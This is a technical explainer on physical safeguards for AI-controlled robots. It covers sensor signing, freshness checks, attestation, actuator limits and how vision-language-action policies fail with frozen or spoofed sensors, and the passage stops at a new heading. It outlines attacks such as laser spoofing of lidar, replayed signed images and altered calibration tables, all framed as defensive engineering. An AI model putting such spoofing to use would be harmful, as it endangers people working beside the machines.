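# Physical safeguards for embodied AI: sensor provenance, actuator limits and emergency stops

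## From an AI model's decision to a moving machine

Physical safeguards for embodied AI are devices and design limits that protect people when an AI model controlling a machine makes a mistake. An embodied agent is an AI system whose outputs move physical equipment, either through its own body or through tools it calls. Examples include robots, drones, self-driving cars and a chatbot that can control a laboratory's pumps. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research group on the safety of such systems, prefer the term "physical AI" and exclude systems that act through a human intermediary. Their definition therefore covers a model that opens a valve itself but not one that tells a technician to open it. The safeguards, none of which depends on the model being right, include evidence of where sensor readings come from, limits on what motors can do, checks between the model's decision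 and the machine's motion, and ways to stop the machine.

Machine safety is much older than AI. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, trace it from functional safety, which aims to prevent harm from hardware breakdowns and software errors, to collaborative robots, which work beside people. For these robots, standards bodies tabulated how much force, pressure and energy a human body can take. In both periods, an engineer had usually written the robot's motions in advance. A learned model generates a motion on the spot from camera images and a one-sentence instruction, and nobody reviews the motion before the machine carries it out.

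### One action through the control loop

In this example, a robot arm on a wheeled base hands tools to a worker. The arm's effective moving mass, roughly the mass a person would feel if the hand hit them, is 10 kg, and the hand travels at 1 m/s. The policy, the learned model that turns observations and instructions into proposed actions, makes 10 decisions a second, while motor control runs at 1,000 steps a second. When something triggers a stop, the system takes 0.1 s to react and then 0.2 s to brake. These are round, illustrative numbers, and real arms vary widely.

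The worker asks for a wrench. A camera on the arm captures an image, and sensors in the joints measure their angles. Driver software converts the raw electrical signals into numbers in known units and timestamps each one. The policy combines the image, the joint angles and the worker's words, and outputs a proposed action, such as moving the hand 10 cm to the left. A motion controller divides that movement into small steps and calculates what each joint must do at each step. The motor drive, a piece of power electronics, turns those commands into electric current, which the motor turns into torque. (Motors, brakes and valves are all actuators, devices that turn commands into force or motion.) The arm moves, and the loop begins again with a new camera image, which shows the hand in its new position and the worker, who may have moved too.

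At 1 m/s, the hand moves 10 cm in the 0.1 s between policy decisions and 1 mm in the 0.001 s between motor-control steps. Motor control therefore makes a hundred corrections for every policy decision. Each correction reduces the difference between the measured and commanded positions of the joints, but doesn't check whether the command made sense. If the policy has mistaken the worker's sleeve for a rag, motor control accurately moves the hand to the sleeve. If the worker is also reaching toward the hand at 1 m/s, the gap can shrink by 20 cm before the policy's next decision.

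Feng and colleagues regard physical motion in the loop as the practical difference between embodied AI and the rest of AI, because an error can then grow before anyone corrects it. The same image-recognition model can be harmless in a photo library and hazardous on a robot. They divide the system into four layers. The lowest contains sensors, actuators and the power supply, and the second contains drivers, the operating system and messaging software. The third contains perception, planning and control, including the learned models, and the fourth contains cloud services, such as software updates and data shared across a fleet. They grant that other divisions work equally well for other purposes, but theirs is good for tracing how a fault spreads between layers. Suppose a driver in the second layer delivers each image 0.3 s late with a current timestamp. Every component above it then works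 as designed, but the policy steers a hand that is already 30 cm from where the image shows it.

### The models that choose the motion

Two kinds of model now serve as the policy in this loop. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs robot motions directly. Engineers train it on recordings of robots at work, usually starting from a model already trained on images and text from the web. Many VLAs output an action chunk, a short run of future movements, at each decision. Alt and colleagues explain that in the VLA π0.5, a separate part of the network produces the chunk by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and reshapes them over several steps into a smooth motion. A language model normally writes one token at a time instead. Chunks make motion smoother, but the robot also acts on each image for longer. If the example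 arm carried out a full second of motion before taking in a new image, its hand would travel a metre based on the old one.

The other kind is a general-purpose language model that moves a machine by calling tools. The model only writes text, but some of that text is commands in a fixed format, such as one to walk forward at a given speed, which ordinary software executes. What the tool does with a command varies widely. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements at the AI company Anthropic. At one extreme, the language model set motor torques itself. In others, it wrote a program to control the robot, trained a new policy by trial and error, or gave high-level directions to an existing policy that handled the joints. In tests with a four-legged robot, for instance, the model sent forward, sideways and turning speeds to a trained walking policy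 and received occasional camera images.

How the model connected to the robot mattered as much as which model it was. Direct control of a legged robot requires about 83 decisions a second, and the language models managed 0.2 to 0.4, so the experimenters had to pause the simulator between decisions to give direct control a fair trial. In the running example, the hand would move for 2.5 to 5 s between decisions at that rate. At full speed it would travel 2.5 to 5 m, which is further than any such arm can reach. A slow model therefore has to move the arm in short steps with pauses, or leave fast control to other software. That software can be a program the model wrote a minute earlier, in which case the machine may be moving while the model is producing no output.

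Many humanoid robots use one model to plan the task and a vision-language-action model (VLA) to turn the plan into low-level commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). In the system that Google DeepMind (2025) introduced, the planner could use Google Search and then gave the VLA a plain-language instruction for each step. The next generation's planner handles tasks lasting several minutes, and the family includes a VLA built to run on the robot itself (Google DeepMind, 2026). A wrong action can therefore start in either model or in the instruction passed between them.

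This division of labour may not last. Berman and colleagues found in July 2026 that the best language model completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it directed a simulated arm by itself, far less than when it supervised a VLA. By October, Toropov's *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026) reported the reverse pattern for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests when it controlled the motion from camera images, but in only 25% at the easier one when it chose from a menu of ready-made movements. The robot was fixed in place, so it did not have to balance, and Toropov had to adjust for the model's slowness. Despite these limits, the trend is fairly clear. In November, general-purpose language models held the top two places in an index by the evaluation company behind Playground's *The Robot Frontier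 Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every model designed for robots.

### What AI-controlled machines can do in late 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest VLA on November 10. Humanoid robots using the model had already worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where they picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, with a 96% success rate. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a planning model kept track of the job while the VLA controlled the arms and hands. The report adds that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the length of the trial. The 96% figure therefore shows that the robots can do real factory work, but not how often rare failures occur.

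AI models' ability to control robots varies widely from task to task. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, kept only its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. Yet all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry into a washing machine. Playground reports fast progress on a different measure, the share of tasks in which the best policy succeeds at least 80% of the time. Across five benchmarks, that share is now 43%, up from 25% three months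 earlier. In the remaining tasks, the best policy still fails more than one time in five, and even an 80% success rate would be too low for a safety device such as a brake.

Skill at a task also doesn't reliably predict how safely a model will behave around people. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first in written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written hypotheticals, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The experimenters designed the scenes to bring out failures, so the 30% rate does not predict how often this would happen in real homes. A model's refusal to obey a harmful instruction is not a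 physical safeguard, because a safeguard has to contain the model's errors, and the refusal depends on that same model understanding the scene correctly.

### Hazards, faults and failures

Safety engineers use "hazard", "fault" and "failure" in narrow senses. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the example arm's moving hand or the sharp edge of a chisel it carries. Both are hazards even when everything works perfectly. A fault is an abnormal condition in a component, such as a frayed cable to a joint sensor. A failure is the loss of a component's intended function. The frayed cable may carry a good signal for months, and during that time there is a fault but no failure. If the cable then breaks and a second sensor takes over, the arm as a whole still hasn't failed.

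A safety function is one whose failure immediately raises the risk of injury. Slowing the arm when the worker comes near is a safety function, but finding the right wrench isn't. The international standard ISO 13849-1 grades how reliably a safety function must work on a scale of performance levels from a to e, each tied to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure counts as dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect anyone, so a failure that only stops the arm unnecessarily doesn't count.

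| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 to 100 million hours |

Designers choose the level by asking how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If the arm could seriously injure the worker, who stands beside it all day but can usually step back, the standard's method leads to level d. The weak end of level d corresponds to one dangerous failure per million hours, or 114 years of continuous running. A thousand such arms, each working 2,000 hours a year, could therefore have two dangerous failures a year between them. Each failure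 would remove a protection, but an injury would still require a wrong movement with someone in the arm's path.

AI models fail at rates orders of magnitude higher than performance levels allow. Suppose that the example arm hands over 60 tools an hour and matches the 96% success rate of the Mercedes-Benz trial. It then botches 2.4 handovers an hour. Nearly all of these are harmless, such as a wrench dropped on the bench or a tool of the wrong size. But if only one botched handover in 10,000 put the worker in danger, the rate would be 0.00024 an hour, too high even for level a. The comparison is rough because performance levels apply to protective functions, not to whole jobs such as handing over tools. Engineers also calculate the level largely from how often parts break, whether a second part can take over, and how many breakdowns the system detects by itself. The calculation doesn't cover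 a policy that misjudges a scene while every part is working. This is the main reason to put the safety function outside the policy.

### Accidents and attacks

Safety traditionally deals with accidents (random faults and unintended interactions), and security with deliberate attacks. Feng and colleagues point out that in embodied AI, accidents and attacks often have the same physical result. Their example is lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse.

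Suppose the wheeled base carries a lidar and the worker is 2 m away, holding up a polished steel sheet. Light makes the 4 m round trip in about 13 billionths of a second. If the sheet deflects the pulse onto a wall and the light returns by the same route, it may travel 10 m and arrive after 33 billionths of a second, so the lidar outputs a distance of 5 m. An attacker can produce the same output by firing a stronger laser pulse into the sensor at that moment. In both cases, the policy receives the same number, and the arm responds as if the worker were 3 m further away than they are.

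A limit on the arm's speed that doesn't rely on the lidar helps equally whether a false distance comes from a random fault or a deliberate attack. Reliability calculations apply less well to attacks, because they assume that failures happen at random. If two lidars each give a false distance in one hour out of 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But an attacker with two lasers can make both lidars wrong at the same time, and can choose when to do it.

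## Sensor provenance: what a signed reading proves

If the lidar on the wheeled base signed every distance it measured, the false reading of 5 m would carry a valid signature, because the lidar itself worked correctly. Sensor provenance is the record of which device produced a reading, when, in what state, and what has happened to the reading since. It can expose many kinds of false data, but not this kind. Anyone who acts on a reading relies on five separate claims. For a camera image of the handover zone, the space where the arm passes tools to the worker, they are:

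- **Origin:** this camera, and no other device, produced the image.
- **Integrity:** nothing has altered the image since.
- **Freshness:** the camera captured the image just now.
- **Software state:** the camera was running approved software at the time.
- **Truth:** the handover zone really is as the image shows it.

An image can be unaltered but an hour old, or recent but from a camera running the wrong software, so integrity, freshness and software state each need their own evidence. That evidence must also reach the policy intact, and any component between the sensor and the policy can corrupt, delay or replace it. The policy can detect such a change only if something added earlier in the route reveals it.

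### Origin and integrity

Evidence for both claims depends on a secret key, a long number stored in the sensor. In the simplest scheme, the receiver has the same key. The sensor runs the image and the key through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short, practically unpredictable string. It sends the result, called a message authentication code (MAC), along with the image. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the two codes. If one pixel has changed, the codes differ, and nobody without the key can compute a matching code for a different image.

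A digital signature uses two keys instead. The sensor signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The robot's computer needs the secret key to check a MAC, so it could also have produced the MAC. After an accident, an investigator with a valid MAC can conclude only that the image came from either the camera or the computer. A valid signature rules out the computer, which can check signatures but can't make them.

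*Signing Right Away* (2025) describes an industry framework that uses MACs inside cameras, on the short link between an image sensor and the processor that receives its data. The two chips first authenticate each other, which keeps out a rogue sensor or an adapter that feeds in video from elsewhere. The sensor then encrypts its data and adds a MAC to every packet or frame. This protection ends at the processor, where software can still change the image.

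Proof of origin also depends on the key staying in the device, because anyone who copies it can sign as that camera. One remedy is to create the key inside the sensor, as in Apple Reference Image, a photo mode that Apple (2026) announced in September for the iPhone 18 Pro. According to *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026), the camera sensor generates its own key pair during manufacture, and Apple says the private key never leaves the sensor. Apple certifies the public key and records which sensor belongs to which phone.

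A physically unclonable function derives the signing key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. In one common type, each memory cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the pattern is different in every chip, so copying a chip's design doesn't copy its pattern. *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (Saito, 2025) recommends such functions for sensors that sign their own data. It also points out that one existing system based on them needs secure registration and stable environmental conditions, and those conditions may be hard to guarantee next to a hot motor.

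### Signing times and the control loop

The example arm moves 1 mm in every millisecond spent on cryptography. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) measured how long four schemes took to authenticate 100 lidar points. In their design for self-driving cars, the main controller picks out points as evidence that an action is safe, so every point needs its own proof of origin. The last column below applies their times to the example arm.

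| Scheme | Signing 100 points | Signing and checking 100 points | Movement of the arm's hand meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing with a shared secret (a MAC) | 0.6 ms | 1.4 ms | 1.4 mm |
| Ed25519 signature | 5.6 ms | 18.1 ms | 1.8 cm |
| RSA signature | 501.8 ms | 506.1 ms | 51 cm |
| DSS signature | 296.9 ms | 805.5 ms | 81 cm |

RSA and DSS, two older signature schemes, are far too slow here. The policy makes a decision every 100 ms, so it would have made five to eight decisions before the lidar points were ready. Signing takes nearly all of RSA's time, which is awkward because the sensor does the signing and usually has the weaker processor. Ed25519, a newer scheme, takes a tolerable 18% of the time between decisions. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the shared secret is probably the best choice in practice. Its drawback is that the sensor and the checker first have to exchange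 it safely. Jackson and colleagues measured these timings in a separate test, and their one-tenth-scale car did not authenticate its lidar data.

Motor control leaves much less time, only 1 ms per step. Suppose the arm has six joints and each joint sensor signs its own angle. The sensors can sign at the same time, but one controller has to check all six readings. At the measured speeds, checking six Ed25519 signatures would take 0.75 ms, or three quarters of every step. Checking six MACs would take about 0.05 ms.

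A faster chip or signing in bulk would shorten all of these times. A lidar measuring 300,000 points a second would need 1.8 s to add a MAC to each point from one second of measurements, so even the fastest scheme would fall behind. One MAC or signature can cover a whole scan instead, but the checker then needs the whole scan even to check only 100 points.

Saito saves more time by signing only occasionally. Each reading includes the hash of the previous reading and of an earlier one, and the sensor signs, for example, every hundredth reading. Changing any reading breaks the chain of hashes that leads to the next signature. If the earlier hash is from three readings back, the chain survives the loss of two readings in a row. But a reading can't be verified until the next signature arrives, which can take 10 s for a camera that takes 10 images a second. That delay is acceptable for an accident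 log but too long for deciding whether to move the arm.

### How a freshness check rejects an old image

The example arm's camera takes 10 signed images a second. At 10:00:00, image 5,000 shows an empty handover zone. Twenty seconds later, the worker reaches into the zone for a wrench, but the robot's computer receives image 5,000 again instead of image 5,200. An attacker may have recorded the image and replayed it, or a faulty memory buffer may have delivered it twice. The signature is valid in either case, because the right camera produced the image and nothing altered it. Without a freshness check, the policy treats the zone as empty and may swing the robot's hand through it at 1 m/s.

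A timestamp is the most direct defence. The camera includes the capture time in the data it signs, and the computer rejects any image more than 0.15 s old. That limit allows 0.1 s between images and 0.05 s for transmission. Image 5,000 is 20 s old, so the computer rejects it. The camera has to set the timestamp at the moment of capture. If a driver stamped late images with the current time and then signed them, the signatures would be valid but the times would be wrong. The camera's and computer's clocks also have to match, because if the computer's clock ran 20 s slow, it would accept image 5,000.

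A counter avoids the clock problem. The computer has already accepted image 5,199, so it rejects anything with a lower number. Counters catch repeats but not delays. If a congested network delays every image by 20 s but delivers them in order, the numbers keep rising and the computer accepts every image.

The computer can also send the camera a random one-time number, or nonce, with each request, and the camera includes it in the data it signs. An old signed image contains an old number, so the computer rejects it. The computer can time the reply on its own clock, so the two clocks don't need to agree. The nonce proves only that the camera signed the image after the request. A camera with a stuck buffer could sign an old picture with a new number, so designers have good reason to combine the nonce with a capture time or counter set by the image sensor.

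Even an accepted image may be 0.15 s old. In that time, the arm's hand and the worker's hand, each moving at 1 m/s, can come 30 cm closer together. A stricter limit of 0.11 s would reduce this to 22 cm, but the computer would then reject images whenever the network took more than 0.01 s. Each rejection leaves the policy without a current view, and if several come in a row, the arm has to slow down or stop.

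How fresh a reading must be depends on its use. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's explanation of how it dates a photograph. The phone collects a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and requests another after taking the photo, so the photo must have been taken between the two. That window is narrow enough to show that a news photograph isn't a year old, but it is too wide for the example arm, whose policy makes 9,000 decisions in 15 minutes.

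### Secure boot and attestation

Secure boot controls which software a device runs when it starts. A small program fixed permanently in the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on. If a check fails, the device doesn't start normally. Remote attestation lets another machine check which software a device is running. The robot's computer sends the camera a nonce. A protected part of the camera hashes the installed software, signs the hash together with the nonce and sends back the result. The computer compares the hash with a list of approved versions. The protected part must be isolated from the camera's ordinary software, because otherwise malicious software could send back the hash of an approved version.

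These methods are well established in computers but much less so in sensors. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) describes three gaps in how these methods protect lidar. A self-driving vehicle's main computer typically has secure boot, but its sensors may not. If a supplier adds malicious code before the manufacturer signs the software, the signature will still be valid. And the signature typically covers the main program but not the calibration tables, which also affect the output. If someone changed a table so that the example lidar's distances came out 10% too long, a worker at 2 m would appear at 2.2 m, and the main program's hash would not change.

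Hallyburton and Pajic would start by building secure boot, signed software and a hardware root of trust (the fixed starting point for all later checks) into the sensor itself. They would back these up with supplier vetting and independent code audits. They would then add attestation while the sensor is running, which isn't yet standard in sensors and is difficult to add without slowing the system down or creating new points of failure. They treat comparisons between sensors as a secondary defence.

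Approved software can still do things it shouldn't. Husain and Nguyen built a small imitation of the cloud service that processes Apple's reference images, and put two versions of the processing program on its approved list. Across 27 photographs, both versions passed every check and returned identical files, but one secretly kept enough data to rebuild a 64-by-64-pixel copy of each photograph. The experiment was about privacy and doesn't show that Apple keeps such data, but attestation has the same limit when the concern is safety. It can show that a camera is running version 3.2 of its software, but only testing or analysis of the software can reveal whether that version freezes in bright sunlight.

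### Where protection begins in Secure ROS 2

ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is a widely used framework for robot software. Its programs exchange data by publishing messages on named channels called topics. The camera's driver might publish images on one topic and the policy motion commands on another. Secure ROS 2 gives the programs certificates that prove their identity, restricts which of them can publish or read each topic, and encrypts the messages. An intruder on the robot's network who has no valid certificate can't read the images or insert false ones.

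Secure ROS 2 starts protecting a message when it enters the communication software. By then, an image has already crossed the sensor's internal wiring and passed through the driver. If something changes the image on the way, Secure ROS 2 receives the false version from a program with a valid certificate, so it authenticates and encrypts it like any other. The computer running the policy then checks the message and finds nothing wrong. The cryptography has worked as designed, but it proves which program published the image rather than which camera took it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) showed on a real robot arm that false data introduced before this point can pass as genuine even when Secure ROS 2 is on.

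Shen and colleagues suggest signing earlier, by having a trusted component in the sensor sign each reading as it captures it and include a counter that can only go up. This is hard in practice because robots rarely use raw readings. The driver may shrink a camera image from two million pixels to fifty thousand before the policy receives it, and even that harmless change invalidates the signature. Either the policy's computer has to receive and check the original image, or the shrinking software becomes part of the trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for the system's safety claim to hold.

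Apple had the same problem, because raw sensor data needs a lot of processing before it becomes a viewable photograph. It solved this by sending the signed raw data to its cloud servers, which check the signatures, process the image and sign the result. A robot that makes 10 decisions a second would have to do this work on board.

### Signed cameras and unsigned robots

Commercial signing has gone furthest in photography, where people increasingly need to tell photographs from AI-generated images. The main standard, C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), attaches a signed record that can state which device made a file and how it was later edited. By 2026, according to *Dream machine* (2026), cameras that sign at capture included top Sony Alpha models, Leica's M11-P and M11-D, the Nikon Z9 and a few professional Canon models. *Trustworthy synthetic visual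 media* (2026) warns that the signed record can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file to another format. So a missing record doesn't show that an image is fake.

In its technical account of Reference Image, Apple (2026) objects that C2PA attaches its data after capture, so a compromise at any later point in the editing chain can go undetected. This objection and the claim that C2PA cameras sign at capture can both be true, because a camera can sign a file a fraction of a second after the shutter closes, when its own software has already processed the image. Apple's sensor signs the raw pixels before they reach the phone's other software. This model is more useful for robots because it protects the reading from tampering in the drivers as well as on the network.

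But Apple's version doesn't meet the needs of a robot, which requires signed images continuously for hours. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the sensor has to restart in a special mode before it can sign. The user has to turn this mode on, and it takes still photographs.

Most other sensors in a robot have nothing comparable. Readings of joint angles, motor currents and contact forces often travel over simple links such as CAN, I2C and SPI, which Feng and colleagues place in the lowest layers of their architecture. In their basic form, these links don't authenticate the sender of a message. Protocols for safety-rated industrial equipment, such as PROFIsafe, add a counter, a time limit and a checksum to each message, which together catch lost, late and accidentally corrupted data. But the checksum doesn't depend on a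 secret key, so an attacker with network access could compute a correct one for a false message.

Adding keys would also complicate maintenance. A technician who replaced a broken joint sensor would have to register the new sensor's key before the arm would accept its readings. The owner would need a way to cancel a stolen key, much as Apple can revoke every photograph from a particular sensor.

### Why a signature can't establish truth

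Suppose someone bumps the example arm's camera so that it points at an empty shelf beside the handover zone. The images are unaltered, 0.05 s old and from the right camera, which is running approved software. But the policy treats the space where the worker's hand is as empty. Signatures, nonces and software checks cannot reveal the mistake because they work on numbers the sensor has already produced. How those numbers relate to the world depends on where the camera points, whether its lens is clean and what light reaches it.

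Photographers face a simpler version of the problem. When Apple described Reference Image, some developers objected that a person could photograph a screen, as InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports. The signature would be valid even if the scene on the screen were invented. Sony's system partly addresses this by adding depth data to the signed record as evidence that the camera photographed a three-dimensional scene, according to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*. Depth data can expose a flat screen, but it wouldn't help with the bumped camera, which would accurately measure the depth of the empty shelf.

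Designers of secure sensor records usually assume that the original readings are true. *IoT Notary* (Panwar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes tamper-evident logs of Wi-Fi connections on a university campus, and assumes that nobody can tamper with or imitate the sensors. Saito assumes that any tampering with the sensor leaves evidence, because a compromised sensor could otherwise produce valid signatures for false values. Jackson and colleagues' design calls for signed readings but still includes the sensors among the components that must be trusted. Signing readings inside the sensor makes it possible to detect changes made by a faulty driver or a compromised network, but the sensor still has to measure correctly, even when an attacker aims a laser at it.

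## Authentic readings that are wrong

A reading can come from the right sensor, unaltered, and still give the policy wrong information. The table groups sensing failures by the input the policy receives, because very different causes can produce the same input.

| Failure | What the policy receives | In the example arm |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen value | The same reading again and again | The camera keeps supplying an image of an empty handover zone |
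| Drift | A reading that moves slowly away from the truth | A joint sensor's error grows as the motor warms up |
| Dropout | Nothing, or a black image | The camera cable comes loose |
| Delay | A true reading of an earlier moment | Images arrive 0.3 s late, when the hand is 30 cm further on |
| Clocks out of step | Readings from different moments, labelled as simultaneous | The policy pairs a new joint angle with an old image |
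| Blocked view | A true image of the obstruction | The arm hides the worker's hand from the camera |
| Misread scene | A good image, which the policy interprets wrongly | The policy takes the worker's sleeve for a rag |
| False physical signal | A measurement of misleading light, radio waves or vibration | The lidar puts a worker at 5 m instead of 2 m |

Small timing errors occur even when nothing is broken. A camera may capture an image slightly before the time on its timestamp, as *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) explains. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured the delays on a real robot. The camera captured the image 18 ms before its timestamp, the image took another 33 ms to arrive, and the joint readings were 26 ms late. With these delays, a robot hand moving at 1 m/s would be 5 cm from where a newly arrived image showed it and 2.6 cm from where the joint readings put it.

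One remedy is to give the policy only images from about the same moment. The robot system in *Pixel* (2026) finds the camera whose latest image is oldest and ignores any image newer than that one. The images then match in time, but one slow camera makes all of them old. The method also relies on accurate clocks. If each camera's clock may be wrong by up to 20 ms, the robot can't be sure which of two cameras' images came first unless their timestamps differ by more than 40 ms.

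A robot can misread a scene even when its sensors work correctly. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six robot models in simulation. In one test, a different object stood where the target usually did, and the success rate of the VLA π0.5 fell from 97% to 22%, although every image was sharp and current. The models often reached for the familiar position instead of finding the target in the image.

False physical signals have different effects on different sensors. They can make a lidar detect an obstacle that isn't there, miss a real one or measure the wrong distance to it. A phantom obstacle usually just stops the robot, but if the lidar misses a real one, the robot may drive into someone. False satellite signals give a vehicle the wrong position. A drone trying to hover would fly away from its true position to correct a movement that never happened. And if a motion sensor registers a false tilt,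 a legged robot may lean the other way and fall, even with nobody nearby and a clear path.

### What policies do when sensors fail

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of black and frozen camera images on two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T. Each simulated arm had a scene camera overlooking the workspace and a wrist camera near the gripper. They disabled only one camera, from the start of a task. The table gives results for 150 runs per condition, in which the models also received the arm's position. The last two columns show how often the arm pressed on something with more than 100 N, roughly the weight of 10 kg, for at least a quarter of a second.

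| Camera input | π0.5 success | GR00T success | π0.5 high force | GR00T high force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 44.7% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 7.3% | 36.7% | 16.0% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 8.0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 0% | 36.0% | 28.0% |

Frozen images were much more dangerous than black ones, probably because a frozen image looks normal. If it shows the gripper 10 cm short of a cup, the policy commands a forward movement, receives the same image and commands the movement again. When the wrist camera froze, the commands pointed in almost the same direction as normal for the first second. Between 2.5 and 4 s, their direction was almost unrelated to the normal one. A monitor that checked only the commands would have detected little wrong in the first second, during which the example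 arm's hand could travel a metre.

The experimenters also ran π0.5 on a real arm, ten times per condition. It succeeded every time with working cameras, nine times with a black scene camera and five times with a frozen one. It never succeeded with either wrist-camera fault. Two of the nine successes with a black scene camera were unsafe because the arm touched something it shouldn't have.

The models output only movements and cannot report a broken camera, so any evidence that they detected the fault has to come from their behaviour. With a black scene camera, π0.5's commanded movements were 24% smaller on average, but with a frozen one they were only 7% smaller. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,000 simulated runs of an older model, π0, with both cameras frozen. The model completed the task in 3% of runs and never made what the experiment counted as a safe stop, partly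 because only the added safeguard had such a stop. A more informative test kept the safeguard's detector but removed its ability to stop the arm. The arm then carried out 259 more actions on average after the detector had found the fault.

A second working camera doesn't reliably make up for a faulty one. In real-robot tests of the π0.5 policy, *LIBERO-VPro* hid the target object from the scene camera while the wrist camera could still see it. Success fell from 100% to 30% on one task and to 0% on another. The wrist camera's view should have exposed the conflict, but the policy had not learned to check one camera against the other.

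How much harm an error in joint sensing does depends on which component uses the reading. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added random errors to the arm position reported to eight VLAs in simulation. Average success fell only from 93.2% to 93.1%, apparently because the models could locate the arm in the camera images. But errors of 2 cm in the motion controller's own position estimate reduced one model's success from 96% to 47%. The model still chose sensible movements, but the controller carried them out wrongly.

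Other models rely more on joint readings. *PredVLA* (2026) tested a very small policy by replacing part of its input with data from an unrelated run. Replacing a quarter of the joint data cut success on one set of tasks by 50 percentage points, while replacing half of the visual data cut it by less than five. Engineers therefore have to test each policy to find out which sensor failures it can tolerate.

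Training on faulty images helps, but it doesn't solve the safety problem. Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 with some black images, which raised its success rate from 2.7% to 53% when the scene camera was frozen. But in one version of the model, the same kind of training raised the rate of unwanted contact from 5.9% to 10% when the wrist camera was frozen. A policy that keeps working with a broken camera may also keep moving when it should stop, so the robot needs a separate way to detect the fault.

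### Range, rate and residual checks

The simplest check rejects impossible values. If a joint can turn only from −170° to 170°, a reading of 400° must be wrong. A rate check rejects readings that change faster than is physically possible. The example arm's hand moves at 1 m/s at most, so its measured position shouldn't change by more than about 10 cm between two images taken 0.1 s apart.

Rate checks work less well on measurements of the surroundings. If the lidar distance to a worker jumps from 2 m to 5 m in 0.1 s, the signal may be false, because the worker can't have moved that fast, or the worker may have stepped out of the beam, so that the lidar correctly measures a wall 5 m away. A frozen value passes both range and rate checks, because it stays within range and never changes.

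A residual test can catch many frozen values. A residual is the difference between a reading and a prediction of it, and the test raises an alarm when

|reading − prediction| > k × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the residual when everything works, and k sets how strict the test is. Suppose σ is 1 cm and k is 3, so the limit is 3 cm. The camera image puts the hand 50 cm along its path, and the arm then moves it forward at 1 m/s for 0.1 s. The predicted position is 60 cm. A working camera might give 59 or 61 cm, but a frozen one still gives 50 cm. The residual is 10 cm, and the test raises an alarm after a single image.

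The test can also catch the bumped camera from the previous section, which was pointing at an empty shelf. The joint angles predict when the gripper should appear in the image, so a missing gripper reveals the fault. The prediction has to come from a different sensor, because if the camera always points at the same shelf, its new images will match its earlier ones.

Drift is harder to catch. If a position reading drifts by 1 mm a second, it changes by only 0.1 mm between images, far below the 3 cm limit. Adding up the residuals over time helps because random errors mostly cancel while a steady drift accumulates. This works only if the prediction doesn't start from the drifting reading each time.

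Yu and colleagues' safeguard compares the motion in the images with the motion expected from the joints and recent commands. It stopped the simulated arm safely in all 2,000 frozen-camera runs, after an average of two more small actions. But an image may also be still because the arm is not moving. The example arm's camera could be frozen while the arm waits and the worker reaches into the handover zone, and the comparison would not reveal the fault.

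Predictions can also replace missing images, but this is riskier. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a model to generate the views of lost scene cameras. The model also predicted the view of the working wrist camera, and the system stopped using the generated scene views if that prediction differed too much from the real image. With this method and training on missing views, GR00T kept 62% of its normal successes, instead of 17%, when the scene cameras failed 30% of the way through a pick-and-place task. But if the worker reached in after the cameras failed, and the wrist camera didn't show the worker's hand, the generated images couldn't include it.

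### When a majority can outvote false readings

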